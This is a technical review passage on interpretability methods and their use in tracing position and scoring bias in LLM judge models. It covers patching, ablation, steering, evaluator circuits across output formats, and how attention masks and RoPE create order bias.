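The estimate assumes that the output responds linearly, which is not always true. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) points out that the method doesn't work when the gradient is zero. This happens if the output measure is the KL divergence (how far apart two probability distributions are) from the model's original output, because that divergence is at its minimum before any change is made. A confident judge causes a milder version of the problem, because small changes barely move its expected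 score, so the gradient will understate what a large change could do. Attribution patching is therefore better for finding candidates than for confirming them.

Path patching restricts the change to one route through the model. For example, an experimenter could alter only what head 7 sends to the MLP in layer 20. This method comes closest of all these methods to testing the normal pathway, because it checks whether the signal travels by the proposed route.

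### Ablation, steering and sparse features

Ablation tests whether a component is necessary for a bias by removing the component's output. The conclusion can reverse depending on whether the experimenter sets that output to zero, to its average over many prompts, or to its value on some other prompt (resampling).

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, and selected 12 neurons that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the correct option by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect. Their values hardly varied between questions, with a median magnitude of about 2.5 and a typical deviation of 0.12. The model depended on that nearly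 constant signal, and zeroing it created a state that ordinary prompts never produce. Yavuz found no evidence that the neurons carried information about the particular question.

Zeroing head 7 might reduce position bias only because later layers depend on a constant that the head supplies. A better test would be to replace the head's output with its output from a prompt that lists the items in the other order, since the output would then stay within its normal range.

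Ablation can also reduce bias by damaging the model's ability to judge, since a judge that picks at random has no position preference. Experimenters therefore need to report accuracy alongside bias, and to compare the result with that of ablating an equally large random set of components. Li and Subramani match their random sets in both number and type of component. Yavuz's neurons show that passing this comparison is not enough on its own.

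Steering adds a chosen direction to the residual stream or to a component's output. An experimenter might take the average activation on prompts with a note of praise, subtract the average on prompts without one, and add the difference to a new prompt's activations. If the score rises, the direction is sufficient to raise scores. The control is a random direction of the same length. When Feldhus and colleagues ran this control on a judge, the random directions lowered ratings that the real direction had raised. To show that praise in a prompt acts through this direction, the experimenter would also have to show that the praise moves activations along it, and that cancelling this movement removes the effect on the score.

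One activation vector mixes many kinds of information, and sparse-feature analysis is meant to separate them. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network trained to express such a vector as the sum of a few directions, or features, from a list of many thousands. A transcoder does something similar for an MLP's computation. A researcher might find a feature that is active when the prompt mentions approval from other reviewers, then ablate it to see whether the score shift disappears. Without the ablation, the evidence is only a correlation and a name someone chose for the feature, and the name may be wrong. Li and Subramani report preliminary evidence that circuits made of such features don't achieve both consistency and specificity either.

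### Why swapped answers don't line up

Patching by position assumes that position 46 in one run corresponds to position 46 in the other. Swapping two answers of different lengths breaks this. Suppose the instructions take up 30 tokens, each answer has a three-token label, X has 12 tokens and Y has 20:

| Positions | X first | Y first |
|---|---|---|
| 31–33 | Label of X | Label of Y |
| 34–45 | All of X | Y, tokens 1–12 |
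| 46–48 | Label of Y | Y, tokens 13–15 |
| 49–53 | Y, tokens 1–5 | Y, tokens 16–20 |
| 54–56 | Y, tokens 6–8 | Label of X |
| 57–68 | Y, tokens 9–20 | All of X |
| 69 onwards | Request for a verdict | Request for a verdict |

Patching position 46 would put the start of a label into the middle of an answer, so a change in the verdict would not show whether order was responsible. The text after both answers still lines up because the total length is the same, so patching at the final position still makes sense. It can show which late components carry the effect, but not where in the answers the effect began. Adding a remark or a reference answer causes more misalignment because it moves every later token.

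If X and Y have the same number of tokens, the first and second slots occupy the same positions in both prompts and stay the same distance from the verdict, so a difference in length can't explain the result. But position 34 still contains a word of X in one prompt and a word of Y in the other, so a patch there changes the content of the slot as well as the order.

An experimenter could instead match the tokens by answer, storing X's vectors from the run where X came first and inserting them where X comes second. Because of the causal mask, the model computed those vectors without access to Y, so the patch tests whether that lack of access matters. If the experimenter patches the residual stream, RoPE still applies the rotation for the new position, whereas patching already rotated keys would carry over the old position too. Comparing the two patches could help separate an effect of the mask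 from an effect of distance.

Feldhus and colleagues required both prompts in a pair to have the same number of tokens, which reduced their data to between 145 and 500 pairs per task. Length still varied from pair to pair, so they counted positions backwards from the end to line up the token before the rating. The two prompts in each pair have the same template but different content, so the circuits they found explain how a judge responds to quality, but the experiment does not test order bias.

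### Position-aware edge attribution patching

Ordinary edge attribution patching adds up an edge's scores over all positions. Haklay and colleagues showed that this can be misleading, because positive and negative scores can cancel and an edge with small effects at many positions can outrank one with a large effect at a single position. They measured both problems in GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model should continue with "Mary". Allowing scores to cancel changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, compared with 3.9% when they applied the same method to different subsets of the data.

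Adding up effects can hide a cause of order bias particularly easily, because the effects may cancel. An attention head that raises the first answer's score and lowers the second's could have a large effect on each answer but a total effect near zero.

Position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP) scores each edge separately at each position. It also covers the connections between positions, which all pass through attention. To score one of these connections, PEAP does the following:

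1. It replaces a single query, key or value in an attention head with the one from the counterfactual prompt.
2. It recomputes the head's output, which changes from z to z*.
3. It multiplies z* − z by the gradient of the output measure with respect to z.

Changing a key alters how much the head attends to a position, while changing a value alters what the head copies from it. For a judge, PEAP could therefore indicate whether the first answer gains from greater attention or from different information. PEAP gives only a gradient estimate, so actual patching has to confirm the result.

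Prompts in a dataset differ in length, so Haklay and colleagues also group tokens into spans with a shared role, such as the subject of a sentence. They call the list of spans a schema. They sum the scores within each span and average them over examples, so one-word and two-word subjects count as the same position. On a task about dates, the position-aware circuits had far fewer edges than the ordinary ones and reproduced the model's behaviour about as well.

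A schema makes it possible to pool many pairs, but its spans must come in the same order in every example. A schema with spans called "answer X" and "answer Y" therefore can't combine the two orders of a swapped pair. Calling them "first answer" and "second answer" would get around this. The answers within each pair must still be the same length, because the subtraction z* − z only works if the two prompts line up token by token.

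### When several circuits fit

Researchers can also trace a circuit for each order separately and compare the two. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, did something similar for addition, where order shouldn't matter either. Sun scored every edge in Gemma-2-2B on 64 kinds of sum, which differed in the number of digits in each operand. The scores formed separate clusters depending on whether the longer number came first or second, and in some cases the model's accuracy differed by more than 20% between the two orders. This is a correlation between circuits and behaviour, which Sun presents as a sign of a potential causal link.

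Different circuits can implement the same mechanism. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five small models on a single copying task, using words of different frequency. The circuits for rare and common words looked different, but they worked about equally well when the team tested them on each other's words. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most of the word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

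To check that the tests could detect a real difference, they were also tried on small transformers trained to follow two different rules depending on a cue, and they did detect two mechanisms. A study of order bias would need the same kind of transfer test, in which the circuit found with one order is run on prompts in the other order.

Chen and colleagues deliberately searched for alternative circuits and found two in GPT-2 that each completed the Mary-and-John sentences with 100% accuracy when everything else was set to zero. One had 1,158 edges and the other 1,289, with only 96 in common. When the team removed the first circuit from the full model, accuracy fell to 46.2%, although more than 90% of the second circuit was still in place. A circuit that works in isolation may therefore not be what keeps the full model working. The second circuit may depend on the few shared edges, or the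 rest of the model may interfere with it.

The circuit a study finds also depends on its method. Li and Subramani applied two attribution methods to the same tasks, and the resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical. Circuits traced with one of these methods for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. If two studies name different heads for the same bias, they may have used different methods on the same mechanism.

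The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, allows some comparison between methods. When Feldhus and colleagues apply its faithfulness score to judges, they use the patching formula but restore a whole circuit at once. Makou and colleagues report that the best average result on the benchmark comes from a version of edge attribution patching that averages gradients along the line between the two inputs.

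Chen and colleagues object that the MIB benchmark rewards small circuits, as if shrinking a circuit must eventually leave one essential core. This seems a fair criticism of treating the highest-scoring circuit as the true one. But a good score still shows that a method finds edges that can reproduce the behaviour, which random edges usually can't.

Researchers also have to restore only the edges they claim are important. Makou and colleagues found that restoring every outgoing edge of the selected components raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

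For a scoring bias, it may not matter much that the circuit isn't unique. If changing head 7 reliably reduces position bias on new prompts without affecting accuracy, the explanation has yielded a useful prediction, even if changing other heads could have had the same effect. But it is much harder to defend the claim that head 7 is the cause of the bias.

### Cases that drop out

The patching formula divides by the difference between the clean and corrupt results, so it is unreliable when that difference is small. With expected scores of 3.50 clean, 3.48 corrupt and 3.52 patched, the effect is 2.0, even though the three scores are nearly the same. Vasava and Jiang therefore keep only pairs whose rating changed. Feldhus and colleagues skip pairs whose expected scores differ by less than 0.05 and report the median effect for the rest.

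These filters are reasonable for the arithmetic, but they also determine which cases are studied. When Li and colleagues reversed the rubric, 53.8% of Qwen3-8B's scores stayed the same, and keeping only changed scores would exclude all of them. The remaining cases would include many that were already close to a boundary and some that changed through random variation. Researchers would also miss components that kept the score steady in the excluded cases. It would help to report the plain change in expected score over all pairs alongside the ratio.

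Averages can also hide opposite effects. A reversed rubric raised some of GPT-4o's scores and lowered others, so the average effect of patching a component might be near zero even if it mattered in every case. Feldhus and colleagues avoid this by flipping the sign of each pair's result where necessary. The corrected average can show that a component matters, but not whether it raises or lowers scores.

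### Testing training as a cause

Patching can locate a bias in a finished model, but it can't show how the bias got there. Checkpoint comparison measures the same bias in copies of the model saved at different stages of training. If position bias is absent after pretraining but appears during judge training, something in the later stage probably introduced it. Vasava and Jiang compare a trained judge with its base model in this way.

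Comparing checkpoints works only if the base model can do the task. Li and Subramani followed circuits through the pretraining of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, and found the circuits' necessity hard to interpret because the model's accuracy was near chance for most of training. Similarly, an early checkpoint that answers "A" to everything may be unable to follow the prompt. Even a clear change between two checkpoints doesn't show which data caused it, since the developer may have changed the data, the learning rate and the prompt format together.

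Controlled retraining is stronger evidence. A researcher could train several judges from the same base model on the same pairs of answers, placing the better answer first in 50% of pairs for some judges and 80% for others. If the second group develops a stronger preference for the answer shown first across several random seeds, the imbalance is enough to cause position bias in that setting. Whether it caused the bias in a commercial judge would still depend on that judge's training data, which developers rarely publish.

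Influence estimates are used to look for the data responsible for a bias without retraining the model. They approximate how much a measure of the bias would change if a given training example had counted slightly more or less, by comparing the gradient of that measure with the gradient of the training loss on the example. The approximation works best for small changes around a finished model. A position preference may come from a slight imbalance across a million comparisons, each with almost no influence, so a list of the most influential examples could miss the cause. Checking such a list means removing or rebalancing its examples, retraining the judge, and measuring the bias again.

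## How judge models compute a rating internally

Two teams have traced how a judge model turns a text into a rating. Feldhus and colleagues compared the circuits behind a 1-to-5 rating with those behind a yes/no verdict, so their study is relevant to inconsistency between output formats. Vasava and Jiang traced the effect of planted errors through two judges trained to score text. Errors are a good reason to lower a score, so their study describes ordinary judging, and its only relevance to bias is in showing where an irrelevant influence could enter. Both teams used pointwise scoring and neither changed the order of answers or rubric levels, so the circuits they found can't show what causes position bias.

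### One judge, two formats

A judge can give conflicting verdicts on the same text when only the output format changes. *Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators* (Lee, Hong and Thorne, 2024) measured this in GPT-3.5-Turbo and four open models with 7 billion parameters each. Five-point scores agreed better with ten-point scores than with ratings on a verbal scale from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree". Yes/no verdicts agreed poorly with ten-point scores on every criterion.

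Newer models have a related problem. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six judges, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2, score the same items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. After rescaling, the scores agreed well on fairly objective tasks such as sentence similarity, but much less on MT-Bench and SummEval. The team suggests that on ambiguous tasks the scale can change how a judge applies the rubric as well as where it places its scores. They sampled at temperature 1, so random variation probably explains part of the disagreement.

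When a judge's answers seem to conflict across formats, it may have computed one assessment and expressed it differently in each, or computed a different assessment for each. Feldhus and colleagues argue for the first explanation. In their example, Gemma-3-12B gave two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake a similarity of 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when the prompt asked whether the sentences were similar. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a judge that answers "Yes" only for scores of 4 or above would give exactly these verdicts.

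### A shared evaluator and separate output branches

Feldhus and colleagues studied Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-3-27B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B on five tasks:

- CoLA: is a sentence grammatical?
- MNLI: does one sentence follow from another?
- STS-B: do two sentences mean the same thing?
- RewardBench: is a chatbot's response helpful?
- Yelp: is a review positive?

Each task had a rating prompt and a classification prompt. For grammar, the model rated how acceptable the sentence was from 1 to 5 with the first prompt, and judged whether it was acceptable with the second. The classification prompts took a yes/no answer, except for MNLI, which has three labels (entailment, neutral and contradiction).

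The team ran position-aware edge attribution patching on pairs of good and bad texts and kept the highest-scoring edges as the circuit. If R is the circuit for the rating prompt and C the circuit for the classification prompt on the same task, then

shared evaluator = R ∩ C

rating branch = R without C

classification branch = C without R

Feldhus and colleagues call the first part the Latent Evaluator and the other two Task Formatters. They hypothesise that the shared evaluator computes a judgment that doesn't depend on the format, and that the formatters turn this judgment into a token such as "4" or "Yes".

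Any two circuits that partly overlap will divide into these three parts, so the division alone is not evidence for the hypothesis. The hypothesis also requires each part to behave as its name suggests.

Some evidence suggests that the evaluator is general across tasks. In Gemma-3-12B, the rating circuits for grammar and entailment shared 61% of their components, and those for grammar and chatbot responses shared 49%. In all five models, the overlap was concentrated in the middle and late layers. In the last layers, the rating and yes/no circuits for STS-B overlapped less than the rating circuits for different tasks did. This is consistent with the two answer formats separating near the output.

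The attention heads fit the hypothesis less well. On the grammar task, Gemma-3-12B's circuits contained 17 heads: three shared by both formats, nine specific to ratings and five specific to yes/no verdicts. The shared heads were in the last three of the model's 48 layers, while heads specific to one format appeared as early as layer 6. Four of the nine rating heads were shared on STS-B. Whether a head belongs to the evaluator therefore depends on the task, and the format affects the computation long before the final layers.

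### How few edges are enough

To test the rating circuits, Feldhus and colleagues ran the prompt with the corrupt text and restored the top edges to their values from the clean run. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 edges recovered nearly all of the difference in expected score between the two runs. Restoring random edges recovered almost nothing. On the grammar task, 200 edges are about 0.014% of the candidate edges in Gemma-3-12B. On RewardBench, Gemma-3-27B needed only five edges.

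The four exceptions came from two models. Gemma-3-12B recovered almost none of the signal on RewardBench and Yelp. Llama-3.1-8B recovered it more slowly on MNLI, and on Yelp its recovery peaked at about 40% before declining.

This is good evidence that the edges are sufficient to carry the judge's response to a better or worse text, but it doesn't show that no other edges could. The team also traced circuits with ACDC, an older method that tests edges one at a time, on ten pairs in each of two models. Only 2% to 3% of the edges were common to both methods, although the overlap in components was larger.

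Irrelevant wording affects the circuits too. When the team reworded the instruction for Qwen2.5-7B on STS-B, the top 50 edges overlapped with the original top 50 by 62%. When they also renamed the prompt's field labels and rephrased the question, the overlap fell to 18%. They don't report whether the ratings also changed, so this shows only that the circuit is sensitive to labels.

### Removing the evaluator

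If the shared evaluator is specific to judging, removing it should destroy a model's judgments and leave most other abilities intact. Feldhus and colleagues merged the evaluators from the grammar, entailment and similarity tasks, zeroed the output of every component in the merged evaluator, and gave the models factual questions. As a control, they removed the same number of heads and MLPs, chosen at random from outside the evaluator, in three trials per model. The table shows percent accuracy on two of the five tests, alongside the average for the random trials.

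| Model | Components removed | Clinical knowledge | Random control | Claim checking | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 head, 9 MLPs | 78 → 48 | 20.3 | 81.5 → 84.0 | 48.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 MLPs | 76 → 47 | 22.3 | 78.5 → 47.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3 heads, 4 MLPs | 79 → 18 | 55.7 | 80.5 → 79.5 | 76.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2 MLPs | 88 → 85 | 63.0 | 87.0 → 81.0 | 74.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3 MLPs | 79 → 82 | 80.0 | 82.5 → 82.5 | 81.0 |

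Feldhus and colleagues conclude that the evaluator is a separate module in every model except Gemma-3-12B, but the evidence is much stronger for some models than for others. Removing three MLPs from Gemma-3-27B did almost no damage whether or not they belonged to the evaluator, so the comparison is weak evidence for that model. In Qwen2.5-14B, the random trials on clinical knowledge had a standard deviation of 31 points, so one very destructive trial may account for most of the gap between removing random MLPs and removing the evaluator's.

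Qwen2.5-7B differs most clearly from the control, but it still lost 30 points on clinical knowledge. Its accuracy on algebra questions fell from 56% to 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options. Its evaluator does matter for factual questions, though it seems to matter less than other components do.

To test judgments, the team instead replaced the evaluator's edges one after another with their values from the opposite text. The judgments collapsed once enough edges had changed, and on MNLI, accuracy often dropped after a single edge. These results support the claim that the edges are necessary. But replacing edges isn't directly comparable to zeroing whole components, so the contrast between collapsed judgments and surviving knowledge is less exact than it appears.

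Removing only the three shared heads in Gemma-3-12B lowered scores on the three multiple-choice knowledge tests by 14 to 18 points, while removing three random heads had almost no effect. But when the model had to complete factual sentences without answer options, removing the three shared heads left accuracy at 60%. Choosing the best option in an exam is a kind of judgment, so these heads may well be evaluating answers there too.

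### Moving a judgment between formats

The most direct test of the hypothesis transfers activations from one format to the other. Feldhus and colleagues ran a rating prompt with a text the model scored highly and stored the shared evaluator's activations. They then ran a classification prompt with a bad text the model would normally reject, and replaced the evaluator's activations with the stored ones. If the evaluator encodes a judgment that the classification branch can use, the verdict should change to "Yes", or to "Entailment" on MNLI.

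The table shows how often it did, in percent. An asterisk marks results based on 26 pairs or fewer.

| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 100.0* | 91.7* | 14.9 | 0.0 | 25.0* |
| MNLI | 99.1 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 0.7 | 4.2 |
| STS-B | 100.0 | 5.1 | 50.0 | 96.8 | – |
| RewardBench | 100.0 | 41.2 | 7.7* | 5.3* | 22.2* |
| Yelp | 66.4 | 31.2 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 |

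In Qwen2.5-7B, transferring activations from a rating prompt to a classification prompt changed at least 99% of verdicts on MNLI, STS-B and RewardBench, each with more than 80 pairs. The transfer never made the model output "5", the token the rating prompt would have produced, so the activations had not simply carried that token over. This is strong evidence that the two prompts produce some of the same judgment-related activity in this model.

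A control that transferred activations from a badly rated text would make the evidence stronger still, but Feldhus and colleagues don't report one. If those activations also produced "Yes", the effect would come from the rating format or from the disruption itself.

In the other four models the transfer usually failed, changing fewer than half of the verdicts in 16 of the 19 remaining combinations. Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures to the output branches and give two reasons. On MNLI the model has to choose among three labels, and a logit-lens reading of Gemma-3-27B's late layers suggests that the signal is spread across all three. They suggest that on RewardBench and Yelp the output branches of larger models respond to a narrower range of activity.

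The number of labels can't be the whole explanation. Qwen2.5-7B changed nearly all of its MNLI verdicts even though MNLI has three labels, and Gemma-3-27B changed none of its grammar verdicts even though the only labels are "Yes" and "No". The second reason mostly restates the result, since the team didn't measure selectivity separately from the failed transfers.

Feldhus and colleagues also ran the transfer in reverse, from a confident "Yes" into a rating prompt with a low rating. They predicted that the signal would spread across the five rating tokens without making any one of them the most likely. In 22 of the 24 combinations, the rating did stay below 4 in more than 93% of pairs.

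The expected score casts doubt on that explanation. If the probability had spread evenly over the five ratings, the expected score would have moved to 3. For Qwen2.5-7B on STS-B, it rose only from 1.59 to 1.78, and for Gemma-3-27B it never changed by more than 0.02. On the grammar task, Qwen2.5-7B's expected score fell from 2.29 to 1.65. In these cases, most of the signal seems not to have reached the rating tokens.

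### Does the inconsistency arise at the output?

Feldhus and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation for a failed transfer. The evaluator's own representation may depend on the prompt format, so that the activity that means "good" in a rating prompt means little in a yes/no prompt. The inconsistency would then begin in the evaluator, and fixing the output stage would not remove it.

They reply with a steering experiment, in which they take a direction from good and bad texts in one task and add it at double strength during another. A direction from grammar ratings raised Gemma-3-27B's average expected score on RewardBench to 4.92, even though transferring the whole pattern of activations into the yes/no prompt had changed only 5.3% of verdicts there. They conclude that the evaluator in that model carries a general judgment direction and that the output branch blocks the full transfer.

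That steering stayed within the rating format, but the team also tested whether a direction from one format would work in another. The results for STS-B ratings allow a close comparison. The second column of scores uses a direction from another task's rating prompts, and the third uses one from STS-B's own yes/no prompts.

| Model | No steering | Other task, ratings | Same task, yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|
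| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.86 | 4.95 | 2.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.04 | 4.97 | 3.47 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3.40 | 4.72 | 2.74 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.94 | 4.98 | 3.01 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3.71 | 4.66 | 3.70 |

A direction from a different task raised the ratings in every model. A direction from the same task in the other format barely changed them in two models, lowered them in two and raised them modestly in one.

Feldhus and colleagues think this failure supports their account because, in their view, the output branch controls how a judgment is turned into a rating. But differences in the output branch can't explain the contrast in the table, because both cases use the same rating branch.

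The direction differs between formats, so the evaluator's activity must differ too. The team's comment on a related control, that the failure reflects "a missing steerable direction", supports this. If no such direction exists, the two formats don't represent the judgment along a shared direction.

A third possibility is that some of the transferred activity landed on the wrong words. The experimenters line up prompts by counting tokens from the end, and a yes/no question is shorter than a request for a rating. The rating prompts for different tasks end in similar wording, so this misalignment would affect them less.

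The team also inspected sparse features in the MLPs of Gemma-3-12B and found some, from layer 25 of 48 onwards, that were active on every rating prompt and seemed to indicate that a number would come next. This suggests that the middle layers already carry information about the format along with the judgment, but the team didn't ablate these features, so the evidence is only a correlation.

Feldhus and colleagues trained a one-dimensional readout of each model's internal judgment, without human labels, and compared it with human scores on three tasks. If the output stage badly distorted a sound judgment, the readout should match the human scores clearly better than the output does. It beat the most likely rating token in 8 of 15 comparisons, but it beat the expected score in only two, both with Llama-3.1-8B. For rating prompts, the output probabilities therefore seem to preserve most of the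 judgment, and much of the loss comes from reducing them to a single token.

The output-stage account fits Qwen2.5-7B best. For the other models, an evaluator that is partly specific to each format explains the results at least as well. A more direct test would start with texts that a model rates differently in the two formats, and check whether the evaluator's activity indicates the same judgment in both. Feldhus and colleagues chose their pairs by the correct labels, so their experiments mostly test how a model tells good texts from bad ones.

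### Planted errors in Themis and Prometheus

Vasava and Jiang studied two models trained specifically as judges. Themis is a version of Llama-3-8B, and Prometheus-7B-v2.0 is a version of Mistral-7B. Both have 32 layers, with 32 attention heads per layer.

The team had GPT-4o insert exactly one error into each of a set of news article summaries. Four kinds of error affected readability (a wrong preposition, a wrong tense, a misspelling or a change of order) and four affected accuracy (a swapped name, a changed number or date, a wrong pronoun or a reversed meaning). GPT-4o also listed the tokens it had changed, so the team knew where each error was in the prompt. They drew 200 pairs per kind of error for each of three random seeds.

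Patching the MLPs near an error had the largest effect at the altered word, in layers 0 to 5. The effect of patching attention depended on the kind of error. For a wrong preposition, it extended to the next two or three tokens, which would help a judge check the grammar. For a swapped name or number, it stayed on the altered word, perhaps because the judge was comparing that word with the article.

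The team then patched only the final position, where the model produces its rating. In Themis, attention had its main effect in layers 13 to 15. The MLPs had their effects later, in layers 17 to 18 and 25 to 27, with the largest in layer 31, the last layer. Vasava and Jiang describe two stages: below layer 15, attention compares the summary with the article and moves the result to the final position, and above it, the MLPs turn that result into a rating.

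Experiments that remove attention heads one at a time support the first stage. In Themis, layers 10 and 11 contained 30.2% of the heads whose removal clearly changed the result, nearly five times their share of all heads. Removing some of these heads moved the rating closer to that of the clean summary, while removing others moved it further away. The rating therefore depends on a balance between heads with opposite effects, which an irrelevant cue could disturb without involving a dedicated "bias head".

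Prometheus fits the two-stage account less well. Its important heads were spread over layers 10 to 15, and attention at the final position also had effects in layers 19 to 21 and 29 to 30. Its last MLP had a negative effect, partly reversing the contribution of earlier layers, whereas Themis's last MLP had a positive effect.

The logit lens showed that the five rating tokens in Themis had almost no probability until about layer 22, and that their probability rose fastest at layer 26. In Prometheus it rose fastest at layer 25. These depths were the same for all eight kinds of error and when the team repeated the experiment on XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries.

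The final ratings varied with the type of error. Themis tended to give a 2 for swapped names and reversed meanings, a 4 for a wrong tense, and a 3 for the other errors. Prometheus was less decisive. Its intermediate probabilities favoured a 5 before layer 25, and this preference never completely disappeared. This could reflect a prior towards the token itself, but the team didn't test it with different labels.

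The two stages suggest how to locate a scoring bias. Suppose that reversing the rubric lowers Themis's score. Restoring the attention output in layers 13 to 15 at the final position would show whether the reversal affects the score through the same pathway as an error in the summary. If restoring that output had no effect but restoring the later MLPs did, the rubric's order would more likely be affecting how the judge writes its rating.

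All of these results come from pairs in which the error changed the judge's rating, because the team discarded the rest. In one analysis, the expected score had to move by at least 0.05, and about 25% to 40% of the readability pairs and 50% to 70% of the accuracy pairs met that threshold. The results therefore do little to explain why some errors leave a judge's rating unchanged.

### What judge training changed

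Vasava and Jiang ran the same patching and logit-lens experiments on Llama-3-8B, Themis's base model. The table shows the average effect of patching an MLP at the final position and the layer at which the rating became visible.

| | Base Llama-3-8B | Themis |
|---|---|---|
| MLP effect below layer 15 | 0.056 | 0.010 |
| MLP effect from layer 15 | 0.131 | 0.151 |
| Rating visible at layer | 28 | 26 |

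The base model moved information to the final position around layer 13 and formed its rating late. In Themis, the early MLPs contributed much less at that position, and the rating appeared two layers earlier. Vasava and Jiang conclude that judge training adjusted a mechanism the base model already had.

Training may have slightly strengthened the later MLPs. Themis averages 0.151 over all eight kinds of error, about 15% above the base model's 0.131. The paper concludes that their strength did not change, but it compares the base model's 0.131 with 0.125, which is Themis's result for swapped names alone.

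The base model changed its rating for only about 39% of pairs, which Vasava and Jiang describe as much less often than Themis. They kept only pairs with a changed rating, so the two columns are partly based on different summaries, which could explain some of the difference between the models. The comparison also covers only one base model and one judge, and Vasava and Jiang leave comparing Prometheus with Mistral-7B to future work. They didn't measure scoring bias in either Llama model, so the earlier rating and the smaller role of the early MLPs could have made Themis more biased, less biased or neither.

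## Attention masks and position encodings as causes of order bias

One common explanation traces order bias to the design of the transformer itself. For a pairwise judge, the argument goes like this:

1. The causal mask and the position encoding make attention depend on where each answer stands.
2. One answer therefore has more influence than the other on the vector at the final position, where the judge produces its verdict.
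3. The answer with more influence gains an advantage, so swapping the answers can change the verdict.

The same argument applies to the levels of a rubric. Its first premise is close to a mathematical fact. Theory and measurement support the second well, at least for ordinary text, but the third is much less certain.

### Why order can matter at all

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* that only the attention mask and the position encoding make a transformer treat positions differently. The MLPs, the normalisation steps and the projections that produce queries, keys and values process a vector the same way wherever it appears. Without the mask and position encoding, a model acting as a judge couldn't tell which answer came first, but it also couldn't tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Every useful language model is therefore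 sensitive to order, and it is harder to explain why that sensitivity becomes a preference for one position.

RoPE applies its rotations to pairs of numbers in each query and key, which one can picture as arrows in a plane. If θ is the angle of rotation per token, one pair contributes this much to the attention score:

|q| |k| cos(θd − ψ)

Here d is the distance between the two tokens. The angle between the two arrows before rotation, ψ, depends on the text and the learned weights. The full score is a sum over many pairs, each with its own θ.

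Suppose θ is 0.01, answer X is 300 tokens before the verdict, and answer Y is 100 tokens before it. If ψ is 0, the cosine is −0.99 for X and 0.54 for Y, so the head favours the nearer answer. If ψ is 3, the cosine is 1 for X and −0.42 for Y, so the head favours the more distant one. *LLM Biases* (2026) concludes more generally that RoPE can cause position bias, but not necessarily in favour of early or recent text. Proofs that RoPE favours nearby tokens need an extra assumption, such as that queries and keys start out almost aligned.

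### How the mask compounds over layers

Take a prompt of three tokens and let each token spread its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, the last token draws a third of its content from each position. In the second layer it again takes a third of each vector, but those vectors are now mixtures. The first token's vector still contains only token 1, the second token's is half token 1, and the third token's is a third token 1. Token 1's share is now

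1/3 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = 11/18

Tokens 2 and 3 have shares of 5/18 and 2/18. More layers make the imbalance worse. The last row of the table includes a residual connection, so half of each new vector comes from the token's own previous vector and half from attention.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Two layers | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Three layers | 79% | 18% | 4% |
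| Two layers with residual connections | 32% | 24% | 44% |

Attention doesn't have to be even for this to happen. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, treat the mask as a graph with an arrow from each token to every later token that can attend to it. Information travels along paths through this graph, one step per layer, and early tokens lie on more paths. Multiplying the attention matrices of all layers up to t gives P(i, j), the share of token i's context that comes from input token j. The main theorem states that P(i, 1) approaches 1 as layers accumulate, while for every later token j

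P(i, j) ≤ C (1 − (j − 1)ε)ᵗ

where C and ε are constants between 0 and 1. The reason is that softmax never gives a token exactly zero weight. Every layer passes a little of the first token's content to all later tokens, but the first token can receive only from itself. Learned attention can slow this process but can't stop it, provided the weights stay bounded.

RoPE can act against the mask. Under the assumption of nearly aligned queries and keys, and counting only the slowest rotation, Wu and colleagues find that the influence of a token at distance x is proportional, up to constant factors, to

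(number of paths over distance x in t layers) × exp(−cx²θ²)

As distance grows, the number of paths increases and the exponential shrinks. With 32 layers, θ = 1/10,000 and c = 1, their product peaks about 40,000 tokens back. Few judge prompts are that long, so in this idealised model the first answer would nearly always have more influence than the second.

The team also trained small attention-only networks to find the one item in a list of eight that matched a query. In the training lists, the matching item was equally likely to be at any position. The trained networks still favoured early items, and this bias was stronger in networks with more layers. RoPE reduced the bias but did not remove it. This is good evidence that the mask can create the bias even when the training data favours no position. But these networks had no residual connections, and their task was retrieval rather than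 comparison.

### What residual connections change

Residual connections let a token keep much of its own content. In the three-token example, this produces a U shape, with the most influence at the two ends. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derives the shape for prompts of any length and finds it in Qwen2-0.5B, a small 24-layer model, before any training. Removing RoPE from the untrained model made almost no difference, because the model's queries and keys point in random directions and rotating them changes nothing on average.

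In Chowdhury's equations, the boost at the end of the U shape goes only to the very last token. In a pairwise judge prompt, that token belongs to the request for a verdict, not to the second answer. Repeating the calculation with four tokens, standing for the instructions, answer A, answer B and the request, gives them 26%, 19%, 16% and 39% of the influence, so the first answer still has a small advantage over the second.

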